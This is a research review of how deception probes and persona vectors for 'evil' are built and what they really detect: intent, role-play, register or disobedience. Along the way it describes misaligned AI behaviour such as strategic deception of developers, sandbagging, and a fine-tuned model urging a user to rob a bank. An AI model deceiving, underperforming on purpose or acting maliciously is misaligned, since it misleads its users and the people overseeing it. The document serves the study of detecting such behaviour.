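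The grouping is some evidence against the role reading. If the deception probes detected only role-play, the probe trained on a role-play pair should have grouped with them. However, the grouping covers only the sixteen kinds of deception and the seven controls, and its deception prompts name no character, so it doesn't settle what the probe trained on the default pair of people measures. Testing how well the role-play control detects lies would be more informative. If it did as well as the default pair, the default pair's success would not be evidence for a representation of deceit.

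The other groups fit the intent claim less well. The forgery prompt tells the model to fabricate details or evidence so that its answer seems more credible, and the counterfeit prompt tells it to make up sources or evidence. Although these intentions are nearly the same, the forgery probe was grouped with white lies and evasion, while the counterfeit probe was in a group by itself. The honest prompts paired with them differ more. One tells the model to cite only real sources, and the other tells it to admit when it can't verify a claim. The probes may therefore depend on details of both the honest and deceptive prompts that have little to do with intent.

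On MASK's known facts, the default probe scored 0.374, meaning it tended to rank true answers as more deceptive than lies. Natarajan and colleagues looked at individual answers the probe misjudged and found that several came from scenarios in which the model spoke for an organisation and its role called for a lie. In one scenario about Boeing, where truthfulness conflicted with loyalty, the model told the truth, and the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive while the probe trained on overt lies did not.

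Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may respond when a model tells the truth in a situation where lying would be proper. The training set would lead us to expect this, because its "deceptive" examples are also true statements from a speaker who was supposed to lie. If the probe detected intent to deceive, it should instead give a low score to a model that tells the truth against its employer's interests, since that model has no such intent.

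A probe that detected intent perfectly might still not identify what drives the behaviour. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it by steering.

### True answers from a conspiracy theorist

The Boeing example is a single case, but von Klinski and colleagues tested the same point on a large scale. They gave three models system prompts for 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a staunch conspiracy theorist. They asked each character and the default assistant the same questions, like whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set. After filtering, 1,486 questions had a true answer from the assistant and a false one from the character for each model.

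At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. Every false answer came from a character and every true one from the assistant, so a role-play detector would have scored perfectly. To remove this clue, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the character's prompt and, separately, both after the assistant's prompt. The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for both probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. A high score means the probe rated false answers as more deceptive than true ones.

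| Prompt before the answers | Probe from the pair of people | Probe from role-play scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer's own prompt | 0.862 | 0.941 |
| The character's prompt for both | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| The assistant's prompt for both | 0.819 | 0.893 |

Role alone doesn't explain the probe's scores. If the probe only detected which character was speaking, it should have failed whenever both answers came from the same speaker. It did fail when both came from the same character, scoring 0.438, but it scored 0.819 when both came from the assistant. Register alone doesn't explain the scores either. The answers have the same wording in the last two rows, so a detector of conspiratorial talk, or of plain falsehood, should do equally well in both. The difference must depend on how the answer relates to the prompt.

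The probes may be detecting whether the model obeys its instructions or training. A model disobeys if it calls the Moon landing genuine while playing a conspiracy theorist, or calls it fake while acting as an assistant trained to be honest. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this explanation with arithmetic and no persona. The system prompt required an answer in square brackets, and they compared the probes' scores for "(13)", the right answer to 7 + 6 in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", a wrong answer in the required format. The probe trained on the honest and deceptive person usually scored the correct answer as more deceptive, with an AUROC of 0.170. The probe trained on role-play scenarios made the same mistake less consistently, with an AUROC of 0.393.

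If the probe had detected only disobedience, the score with the character's prompt would probably also have been far below 0.5. The score of 0.438 looks more like the result of the probe flagging both falsehood and disobedience, with the two tendencies nearly cancelling out. The design of the training set makes such a mixture plausible.

The probe might also measure honesty against the character's beliefs, so that a flat-earther who says the Earth is round is lying. Von Klinski and colleagues invented a character called Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and told the model that its reply could agree or disagree with her. On Llama, the probe trained on the honest and the deceptive person mostly matched arithmetic (0.747), and on Gemma 4 31B the match was stronger (0.883). On Gemma 3 27B, it matched Nora's beliefs instead (0.179). Whose beliefs the probe follows therefore varies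 between models, even when the training data stay the same.

The probe trained on role-play scenarios did better in the main test on Llama and both Gemma models. With the character's prompt before both answers, it scored 0.751 on Gemma 3 and 0.838 on Gemma 4, while the probe trained on the pair of people scored 0.613 and 0.607. This fits the difference between the training sets, since a probe is more likely to learn something about lying when both sides contain a character and only one contains a lie. So how the researchers arrange characters in the training data may matter more than whether the data contains them.

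Characters don't seem to be the source of the disobedience problem either. Another probe learned from true and false statements that followed a plain request to state a fact, with no character or mention of honesty, and it scored even worse on the bracket test, at 0.105. Von Klinski and colleagues then added questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, and labelled the correct, disobedient answer as honest. The bracket score rose to 1.000, and the score with the character's prompt before both answers rose from 0.885 to 0.976. The first gain is unsurprising because they designed the new data for that purpose. The second suggests that the trouble with characters came partly from disobedience, or from the related fact that a model is unlikely to produce a disobedient answer.

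This can't be the whole explanation. One probe reads the model's activations after the model is asked whether it lied. On Gemma 4, this probe passed the tests for obedience, likelihood and the character's beliefs, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

### From role-play to multiple choice

Role-play scenarios did better than the honest and deceptive people in those tests, but preliminary results suggest that the scenarios have their own problems. These results come from two sets of experiments that an independent researcher posted on a forum in 2026, which have not been peer reviewed. The experiments used models with 1 to 9 billion parameters that read answers written by Llama 70B, so they do not contradict the original results on the larger model.

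The researcher trained probes on 287 role-play dialogues and tested them on sandbagging answers. In all five models, the probes usually scored sandbagging answers as less deceptive than honest ones, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. More generally, probes trained on one of three deception datasets averaged 0.88 to 0.91 on unseen examples from the same dataset, but only 0.468 on the other two.

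Role-play detection alone doesn't explain a reversal, because probes that had learned only to detect role-play should have scored at chance on the multiple-choice questions. A reversal requires some feature that correlates with deception in the dialogues and with honesty in the sandbagging answers. The researcher first suspected the format, since the dialogues are free-flowing speech and the sandbagging answers follow a rigid layout with tags. A probe trained on the sandbagging set scored 0.99 or more even in the smallest model, which also suggests a shortcut.

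The second experiment tested this by replacing each sandbagging answer with one fixed sentence that gave only the chosen option. The researcher chose the method in advance and ran the experiment on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Tokens averaged | Original answers | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| The last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

When the researcher averaged the last four tokens, the probe no longer ranked the original answers backwards, but it did little better than guessing. The fixed sentence improved one score and worsened the other, so the reversal depends heavily on which tokens are averaged. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of tokens hardly mattered, but their training pairs had identical text, so format had less chance to affect the results.

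It remains unclear what the reversed probes detected. The fixed sentence removed both the model's reasoning and its formatting. A score based only on which question set an item came from also predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946, but nobody has yet shown whether the probes used this simpler clue.

### Whether a role-played lie is deception

All these tests assume that someone has correctly labelled the answers as honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the original detector, doubt that this is possible when the model is playing a character. They want detectors for strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to achieve something. A poker player's bluff is strategic because it depends on what the player thinks an opponent will believe. A stick insect's shape deceives birds without any such reasoning, and a dog that whines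 at the door may just have learned that whining gets it into the garden.

It is hard to get default assistants to deceive anyone, so researchers often put them in fictional situations that encourage deception. Smith and colleagues compare the model in these situations to an actor, who knowingly says false things to an audience that knows they are fictional. The model may not intend to deceive the person it is talking to, in which case a perfect detector of strategic deception should not flag the response, but the test would count this as a miss.

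Their evidence comes partly from MASK. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, most of the models rated most types of MASK prompt as much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues concede that the questions themselves may have made the models suspicious, so the answers don't establish what a model represents while it is playing the part.

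The word "pretend" seems to matter too. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. They think the prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false claim was not a lie. "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect. By analogy, "Pretend you're a dishonest person" may leave the model's beliefs alone but also lead it to treat everything that follows as a performance. That would help researchers who need the model to know the truth, but would be a problem if they also need it to intend to deceive.

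The same doubt applies to the insider-trading test, because Alpha is also a character. Training a probe on a model playing one liar and testing it on a model playing another can show that the probe transfers between roles, but not whether it would catch a model that deceived its developers for its own reasons.

There are still good reasons to use role-played lies. A model that deceives strategically will often have to say things it believes to be false, and such statements are much easier to produce than genuine plots. Smith and colleagues consider a detector of known falsehoods worth pursuing for that reason, but they add that role-play causes problems there too, because it is unclear whether fiction should count as false. Von Klinski and colleagues argue more practically that false medical advice can harm a user whether or not the model was acting. To catch such advice, the right label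 is "false by the assistant's own standards", regardless of intent.

Detectors trained on simple cases may also generalise to serious ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that nobody can check it without clear examples of strategic deception, and that a developer would need such a check before pausing a deployment based on a probe's output. They suggest studying systems that act as well as talk, because an action that contradicts a model's statements is better evidence of its beliefs than another statement would be.

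The comparison with an actor is less straightforward if the default assistant is itself a character, as Marks and colleagues propose, because there would be no speaker behind the role whose sincere beliefs could determine whether it was lying. Researchers can still test whether a behaviour persists when the role ends. In MASK scenarios, Gemini almost always dropped its character and identified itself correctly once Smith and colleagues told it that it could stop role-playing. Deception that stops this easily is a poor proxy for deception that a model would try to maintain.

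## Trait vectors from the prompt "You are an evil assistant"

*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) replaces the honest and dishonest people with an evil assistant and a helpful one. A chat model already plays a helpful assistant by default, so only the evil prompt gives it a new role. The vector also comes from answers the model itself writes in each role. Both choices should make the differences in role and register larger than they were for the honesty vector.

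### From a description to a vector

The method starts with a plain-language description of a trait. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) reuse Chen and colleagues' prompts for evil and reproduce them in full in *Steering at the Source*. The description of evil covers harming and manipulating people "out of malice and hatred" and taking satisfaction in their pain.

Five pairs of system prompts turn this description into instructions. The prompts on one side begin by telling the model that it is an evil assistant, and those on the other side that it is a helpful one. One pair continues:

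- Evil: "Prioritize destruction, torment, and suffering of humans in your responses"
- Helpful: "Prioritize protection, support, and wellbeing of humans in your responses"

The model answers the same 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, which gives 200 answers. The questions can be quite ordinary, such as one in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) about what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. The researchers keep only the answers that clearly show what the prompt asked for. They average each answer's activations over all its tokens, then take the difference of means between the evil and helpful answers.

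The filter excludes answers that fail to express the trait from the average, but it also favours answers that express it obviously. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which looks for these vectors in models at earlier stages of training, acknowledges that it could miss weaker forms of a trait because answers must express the trait strongly enough to pass.

### What changes besides the trait

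All four terms of the sum D = C + R + M + I are likely to be large here.

| Term | Evil side | Helpful side |
|---|---|---|
| Concept (C) | Tries to harm people | Tries to protect them |
| Role (R) | A character far from the default assistant | Close to the default assistant |
| Register (M) | Open malice | Kindness and ordinary politeness |
| Interaction (I) | Anything specific to a villain's way of doing harm | Anything specific to an assistant's way of helping |

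Izawa and colleagues call the second set of prompts "neutral", but these prompts instruct the model to show compassion and care for humanity. C therefore runs from cruelty to active kindness, and an indifferent answer would probably fall in between.

As the first section explained, subtracting the helpful assistant removes almost none of the evil assistant's displacement from the default, so nearly all of that displacement stays in the vector as R.

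The register difference comes partly from what the prompts ask for. One tells the model to "show malice" in its answers, and another tells it to show hatred toward humanity. An assistant that calmly recommended a ruinous investment would do harm without following either instruction. The answer might also fail the filter, because Izawa and colleagues tell their judge to look for malice and list satisfaction in human pain as a possible sign of it.

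The rest of M comes from averaging over the answers. Zou and colleagues used identical text, but an evil answer and a helpful answer to the wallet question may differ in nearly every word. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) takes a similar average over 50 pairs of harmful and harmless answers. It warns that this direction may encode the answers' content or style, and does not treat it as a direct measure of misalignment.

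Role and register are also hard to separate in a chat model, because its default character is partly a way of talking. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers train a model's character largely by controlling the language in its training data, for example by removing stock phrases such as "Certainly". When a model drops that character, its way of talking will usually change too.

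These problems are probably worse for evil than for the other traits that Chen and colleagues studied. The hallucination prompts tell the model to make up a plausible answer when it doesn't know something, and the opposing prompts tell it to admit uncertainty. A model can follow either instruction in its usual voice. The prompts still pair "assistant" with an unusual adjective, but an assistant that makes things up is much closer to the default than one that hates humanity.

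### Evidence from steering and fine-tuning

Steering shows that the evil vector affects behaviour without the evil prompt. Izawa and colleagues added the vector while models responded under the helpful system prompts, and the judge's scores for evil rose. Subtracting the vector under the evil prompts lowered the scores.

The judge's scores broadly agree with human opinion. Zeng and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues validated their judge against human ratings. Izawa and colleagues ran their own check, in which three people each compared ten pairs of answers per trait. They agreed with the judge about which answer was more evil 86.7% of the time, although the choice was fairly easy because each pair contained a high-scoring answer and a low-scoring one. This agreement makes it unlikely that the trait exists only in the judge's scores, but it is consistent with all three readings, because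 human readers would also call a theatrical villain evil.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, provides a different kind of evidence. Chen and colleagues found that when fine-tuning moved a model's activations farther along a persona vector, the corresponding trait tended to change more. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that they also used the vectors to identify training data that would give a model the trait.

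This is better evidence than steering that the vector captures something general. The fine-tuned model isn't prompted to be evil, so the vector can't represent only the word "evil" or obedience to that instruction. But the vector could still represent leaving the default assistant role. If Marks and colleagues are right that fine-tuning can select a different character, such a vector would also predict the change. The vector could also represent a villainous register. If the training examples sound villainous, they would score high on the vector and teach the model to talk the same way.

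Harmful training data written in an ordinary voice would be a better test. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) comes close, using a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The paper identifies the features that changed most distinctively in training and compares them with persona vectors built by Chen and colleagues' method. The main misalignment feature, which produced several kinds of harmful behaviour when used for steering, was also the most similar to the persona vectors. Its cosine similarity with a toxic persona vector was 0.171, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap.

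The overlap is probably real, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. But it is small. Only about 3% of one unit vector's squared length, the square of the cosine, lies along the other. The feature was just as similar to a refusal persona, at 0.175, so the overlap may not be specific to evil. Earlier work had found similarities close to 0.4. *Delta-Crosscoder* suggests that its method merges several harmful behaviours into one broad feature, which would explain the lower figure. Even so, these results give little reason to think that the evil vector and the effect of harmful fine-tuning are the same.

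Measuring what a model does would also help to rule out register as an explanation. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steers models with persona vectors while they play strategic games, and reports that their rhetoric and strategy can diverge. A judge that reads only the prose could therefore overestimate how much a vector has changed a model's behavior.

### A hallucination vector that changes refusals

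A persona vector can also contain things that none of the three readings covers. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) used Chen and colleagues' extraction method unchanged to make vectors for sycophancy and hallucination. They added each vector during fine-tuning on data that encouraged the same trait, then removed it afterwards. In this "preventative steering", the vector is meant to supply the trait during training so that the model learns less of it.

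They measured the trait and how often harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark succeeded. The table compares models trained without the hallucination vector to models trained at the highest steering strength.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, without vector | With vector | Hallucination score, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
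| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector meant to prevent hallucination was far more effective at preventing compliance with harmful requests. Most of the change in refusals came at moderate strengths, where hallucination scores were still above 96%. General knowledge scores and coherence barely changed, so the models had not simply stopped working.

The prompts may explain this, since the hallucination prompts require the model to always supply an answer, while under the opposing prompts it often admits that it can't. The vector may therefore partly encode answering rather than declining, and adding it during training could reduce the pressure on the model to learn that tendency itself. The tendency would be part of the difference the prompts define, although few people would expect it from the label "hallucination". Tang and colleagues also attribute the effect partly to the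 training data. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to weaken refusals by itself, since the success rate on Llama was only 8% after training on the sycophancy data. The vector may mostly counteract this weakening.

The effect varied by trait and benchmark. With the sycophancy vector, success on HarmBench rose slightly for Llama, from 8.2% to 11.9%, and fell from 20% to 14% for the smaller Qwen model. On a third benchmark, XSTest, both Qwen models still often complied with unsafe requests, even with the hallucination vector. Each result comes from a single training run.

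Tang and colleagues did not test evil, but its contrast seems at least as likely to involve refusal as the ones they tested. The filter removes answers to the evil prompt in which the model refused to play the role, so in all the rest it agreed to do something it would normally refuse.

### Villains who shout

The evil vector also depends on how well the model plays a villain. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading chat models portray 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. The prompt told the model it was an expert actor and gave it the character's profile and a scene. Another language model then deducted points for speech, thoughts or actions that didn't fit the character, with larger deductions for more serious lapses.

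| Characters | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the models had trouble with selfishness even without outright malice. Among the villains' traits, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness lost the most points. The pattern was almost the same whether the prompt told the model that it was the character or that it was playing the character.

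In one example, two scheming rulers, Maeve and Erawan, are supposed to probe each other for weaknesses. A version of Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which Maeve called Erawan an "arrogant fool" and he threatened to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6, which scored highest at playing villains, wrote calculated smiles and subtle provocations. Yi and colleagues describe the shouting match as a common failure, in which models replace manipulation with plain aggression. They attribute it to safety training, which they think may discourage deceptive language more than hostile language.

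The decline in scores is well supported, but its cause is less certain. Yi and colleagues did not compare the same model before and after safety training, and scheming characters may simply be harder to write. Negative traits lost 3.41 points on average and positive ones 3.16, a modest gap. Loyalty in moral paragons lost more points (3.43) than cruelty in villains (3.33), so the models also have difficulty with good traits.

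If the model also caricatures the evil assistant, the caricature would enter the vector directly. Suppose that a share p of the evil answers gloat or threaten, and that this moves their activations by g. The average over the evil answers then includes p × g, and subtracting the average over the helpful answers doesn't remove it. With more questions, the estimate of p × g would be more precise, but the term would remain in the vector. The evil assistant may be easier to caricature than Maeve, because the prompt gives it no history and no aim beyond causing suffering.

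This link is an inference, since Yi and colleagues extracted no vectors. Their models were also mostly much larger than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models common in persona-vector research. Scoring the evil answers for theatricality, separately from harmfulness, would show how large p is.

A probe that had mostly learned g would fail to detect a polite adviser who was steering a customer towards ruin. Deceit and manipulation are among the things a developer would most want an evil vector to detect, but the models' portrayals of them were weak.

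### Three attention heads for six characters

Izawa and colleagues provide some evidence about how far persona vectors depend on style. They measured how much the output of each attention head contributed to the persona vector at that head's layer. Attention heads are the components within each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The study covered vectors for evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a defeatist character they call "loser".

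In Qwen 2.5 7B, the same three attention heads in one layer were among the top contributors for all six traits. Llama 3.1 8B also had three such heads in a single layer. Izawa and colleagues call them Style Modulation Heads. Steering any one of them raised trait scores. In Qwen, switching off the high-contributing heads in three layers sharply lowered trait scores, even with a system prompt written to elicit the trait, while coherence and general knowledge stayed stable. Switching off random heads did not have this effect.

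Evil and humour have little in common as concepts, so heads that serve both seem more likely to be involved in playing a character or adopting a style. But all six contrasts set a helpful assistant against some other kind of assistant, and the heads may simply carry the system prompt's instructions into the answer, whatever those instructions are. Sharing heads also doesn't mean that the vectors for evil and humour point the same way, because one head can write different directions for different traits.

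The heads also helped to separate a persona from the incoherence that strong steering often causes. When Izawa and colleagues added the vectors to the residual stream, as is usual, the text became incoherent at high strengths, and faster when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed one. Scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even when the text no longer made sense.

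Steering only the selected heads gave the best balance between trait expression and coherence in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. Some of the nonsense in strongly steered text therefore arises because of where researchers add the vector, and this may include some of the absurd lies Vogel got from Mistral.

The three exceptions on Llama were amplifying evil, sycophancy and hallucination, where steering the whole residual stream after the attention step worked better than steering the heads. Izawa and colleagues also found that amplifying harmful traits through the heads sometimes damaged general knowledge and instruction-following more than the usual method did. They conclude that harmful responses are "not just stylistic artifacts". This is plausible, but side effects on general tests are rather indirect evidence for it.

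Izawa and colleagues also noticed that incoherent answers often contained words in capitals and few line breaks, which they think may come from amplified emotion. They saw this mostly for passion, humour and sycophancy, and less often for evil. If the evil vector consisted mainly of ranting, we would expect more capitals. However, this was an impression from reading samples, and a model can gloat like a villain without using capitals.

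Such heads were spread over several layers in two larger models, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen, so a clean division between persona and everything else may be easier to find in small models.

### Fifty-three traits and a refusal

Zeng and colleagues extended the method to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. A steerable trait started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. A trait was intractable if it started low and barely changed with steering, or if the method had no usable data for it.

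| Kind of trait | Number | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists' behaviour | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General style and disposition | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, with evil left out |
| Primary school teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Carrying out tasks as an agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

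Steering mostly moved the models towards things they don't do by default, partly because a trait that starts at 90 on the scale can gain only 10 points. Hyperbole was among the five most steerable traits in both models, which suggests that a large steering effect doesn't necessarily reflect a deep change in the model.

A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked ten of the therapists' traits as undesirable, and none of the ten was natural in either model. Training has apparently given the default assistant many good traits and few bad ones. This is a problem for any vector for a bad trait, because moving towards the trait also means moving away from the default assistant. The "evil assistant" prompt increases the overlap between C and R, but some of the overlap comes from the model itself. As Zeng and colleagues note, other researchers have found a direction for the default assistant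 that resists drift.

Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of the general traits. In 40 pairs, both traits became much weaker than when steered alone, and both traits were steerable in all 40. Pairs that included a natural trait never failed in this way. A shared role component would help explain the result. If the two vectors have components r₁ and r₂ along u, the direction away from the default assistant, adding both at strength α moves the model by α(r₁ + r₂) along u. This may take it too far from its default to write well in either character. They did not test this explanation, and the vectors could interfere for other reasons.

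They acknowledge that they did not compare their vectors with random vectors of the same length or with vectors from shuffled labels. Without these controls, some of the changes could come from disturbing the model in any direction. One of the two models also served as the judge, so it graded its own answers.

The evil trait needed a different method in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write evil answers when the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, which left no examples on that side of the contrast. Zeng and colleagues estimated a direction from a related model that did not refuse, and found that this direction could also influence gpt-oss-20b. Some refusals remained in the model's written reasoning, where it detected that it was heading towards harmful content and changed course. The researchers do not claim to have found a unique direction for harmfulness.

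A failed extraction is weak evidence that a model has no representation of evil, because the method requires the model to perform the trait as well as represent it. Successful extractions are also limited, because they come only from models that comply with the role-play prompt, and only from answers in which a judge clearly recognized the trait.

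## Evil directions found without an evil-assistant prompt

The evil vector in the last section came from a chat model told to be an evil assistant. It probably mixes harming people with dropping the default assistant persona and talking like a villain. Researchers have also found evil directions without giving a chat model that instruction. Some used a base model, which is trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Others compared models that became malicious during fine-tuning with the original models.

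### A character called Alex

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* extracts evil vectors from OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published snapshots from throughout its pre-training. During pre-training the model only continues text, so there is no assistant for a prompt to address. The paper therefore replaces Chen and colleagues' system prompt with a description of a man called Alex, and each question with an unfinished sentence, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". Alex sets out to cause suffering in one description and is devoted to human wellbeing in the other. The rest of the method, including the judge's filter, is much the same.

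This removes most of the role difference in the evil-assistant prompt, because both descriptions present a character and neither departs from a default assistant. But Alex is still a character, and the evil Alex's description gives him a personality and a way of talking as well as an intention to harm. He speaks with "a quiet malice" and takes satisfaction in pain.

For evil, the researchers tried two more formats. In dialogue, the model reads a few exchanges in which Alex gives cruel or kind advice, then writes Alex's reply to a new question. In narration, it reads some short stories, then continues a new one from a neutral opening, such as a person gaining access to private information. The researchers then tested the vector from each format on all three formats. The table shows how much the evil score rose, on a scale from 0 to 100, from a baseline between 1.3 and 1.9.

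| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Narration | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |
| All three pooled | +9.0 | +20.1 | +8.3 |

Every rise except the +3.7 was statistically significant, so the vectors are not tied to one format. The rises were modest on average but varied widely between answers, which suggests that some continuations became very evil while many barely changed.

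The narration vector's lead on dialogue is less certain. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure with a different judge, the dialogue vector did best on dialogue, averaging 47.8 against 33.9 for the narration vector. On Apertus-8B, a second open model, the best vector for each test format came from that format.

They also ran the two controls that the study of 53 traits lacked, random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels. Both had effects close to zero, while the real vectors' effects were three to ten times larger. The rise in evil is therefore specific to the real vectors, but this doesn't show which reading is right, because a vector for theatrical villainy would also pass both controls.

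The three vectors point in rather different directions, with cosine similarities all below 0.5 and about 0.43 to 0.48 in a check across the two judges. Noise in the judging is not the main reason, since vectors from the same format but different judges had similarities of 0.93 or more. Suppose each vector is the sum of a common part and a format-specific part, and all these parts are orthogonal. The cosine between two vectors of equal length is then the common part's share of the squared length, here slightly under half. The common part could represent harm, but it could also represent a villain, because all three formats contain one.

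If the vectors' effect came only from the part they share, pooling the formats should have helped, because the parts specific to each format would partly cancel. The pooled vector ranked first only on narration. However, descriptions probably dominated the pool, because 72% of the description pairs passed the judge's filter, compared with 28% for narration and 14% for dialogue.

### Evil stories in plain language

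The narration format also partly controls register. Leading chat models often refused to write evil example stories, so the researchers drafted the stories with a Llama model modified to stop it refusing, then filtered and rewrote them by hand. In the prompt for Llama, they banned names, metaphors and "poetic, dramatic, or emotional phrasing", and asked for a matter-of-fact tone. The resulting stories should resemble the harmful plan in businesslike prose suggested as a test in the first section. The vector from this format steered all three formats, so an evil vector does not seem to need theatrical examples.

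But the ban applied only to the example stories. OLMo wrote the continuations that supplied the activations, and only the examples kept its style plain. The examples were not entirely plain either. In the one the researchers print, "a sly smile" appears on the schemer's face. When steered, OLMo continued one narration prompt with a man who longs "to wreak havoc on the entire world" at the press of a button.

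The prompt for Llama also begins by telling it that it is an evil assistant, and repeats Chen and colleagues' definition of evil. OLMo never read this instruction, but it imitated stories that began as another model's attempt to follow it. The narration vector is therefore still linked to the evil-assistant instruction, but only indirectly.

Another hint that register matters comes from a vector the researchers made for impoliteness, which is mostly a matter of tone. On a two-dimensional map, the evil and impoliteness vectors moved in parallel during pre-training, and the researchers suggest that the two may be intertwined. This is only a hint, because a two-dimensional map can distort distances between vectors with thousands of dimensions.

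### Sadists, schemers and zealots

The researchers sorted OLMo's evil continuations by the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, attacks by people whose pride is threatened, harm in the name of a moral cause, and sadism, or pleasure in causing pain. Sadism became more common early in OLMo's pre-training, while threatened pride and moral causes stayed rare. Sadism also increased in Apertus.

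The prompts probably explain part of this pattern, as the researchers acknowledge. The evil Alex enjoys causing pain and has no cause to fight for, so more sadism could mean that the model got better at following his description. The judge may also have undercounted idealism, since it missed three of the seven idealistic answers in a small check against human labels.

Even so, the selection affects what the vector is likely to detect. If sadists and schemers wrote most of the "evil" text used to build it, the vector may respond weakly to someone who does harm on principle.

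The format also changed which kind of evil appeared under steering. In OLMo, the dialogue vector produced noticeably more idealism and very little sadism, while in Apertus it produced more sadism. The vectors seem to contain some of the villain's motives too, because if they all encoded a single concept of evil, we would not expect the format to affect whether a character hurts people for pleasure or for a cause.

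### From the base model to the chat model

The researchers could extract a working evil vector after only about 0.22% of OLMo's pre-training. Vectors from early snapshots still steered the finished chat model towards evil, although their cosine similarity with the final base model's vector started at about 0.3. Training the model on preferences between better and worse answers weakened their effect on evil but did not eliminate it.

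This is good evidence against the simplest role reading of evil, in which the direction encodes only a departure from the default assistant. Such a direction could hardly come from a model that had not yet learned to be an assistant. The result also fits the account of Marks and colleagues, in which post-training selects from characters that the model already knows. But under that account, a fictional villain could carry over into the chat model as easily as a concept of harm.

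The result is less clear for the second model, Apertus. Evil vectors from most of its pre-training had almost no effect on its chat version, and only those from about 13 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens onwards worked well.

### The toxic persona feature

A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, may behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. This tendency is called emergent misalignment. When a user needed money quickly, one model fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice told them to rob a bank.

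Nobody tells such a model to be evil, so comparing its activations with the original model's gives a direction without a villain prompt. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, did this with GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a few features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. Their dictionary had 2.1 million features and came from GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text, with no contrastive pairs or labels. The search had three steps:

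1. They measured how much each feature's activation rose on 44 prompts after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, and kept the 1,000 features that rose most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.
3. They read the texts that activated those ten features most strongly.

They called the strongest feature the "toxic persona". Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In their main comparison, the feature's average activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

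In web text, the feature responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable people, such as wartime airmen joking about firing into mansions. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that describe a lawless character for the model to play. It distinguished these prompts from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93 and from ordinary requests with one of 0.96. Wang and colleagues conclude that the feature represents a character with consistent traits rather than a particular trait.

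The 0.93 supports them, because a feature for harm in general should also respond to jailbreaks that use no character. But every character in the comparison was transgressive. A matching set of harmless roles among the ordinary requests, such as a harmless pirate, would have shown whether the feature responds to playing any character or only to playing a bad one.

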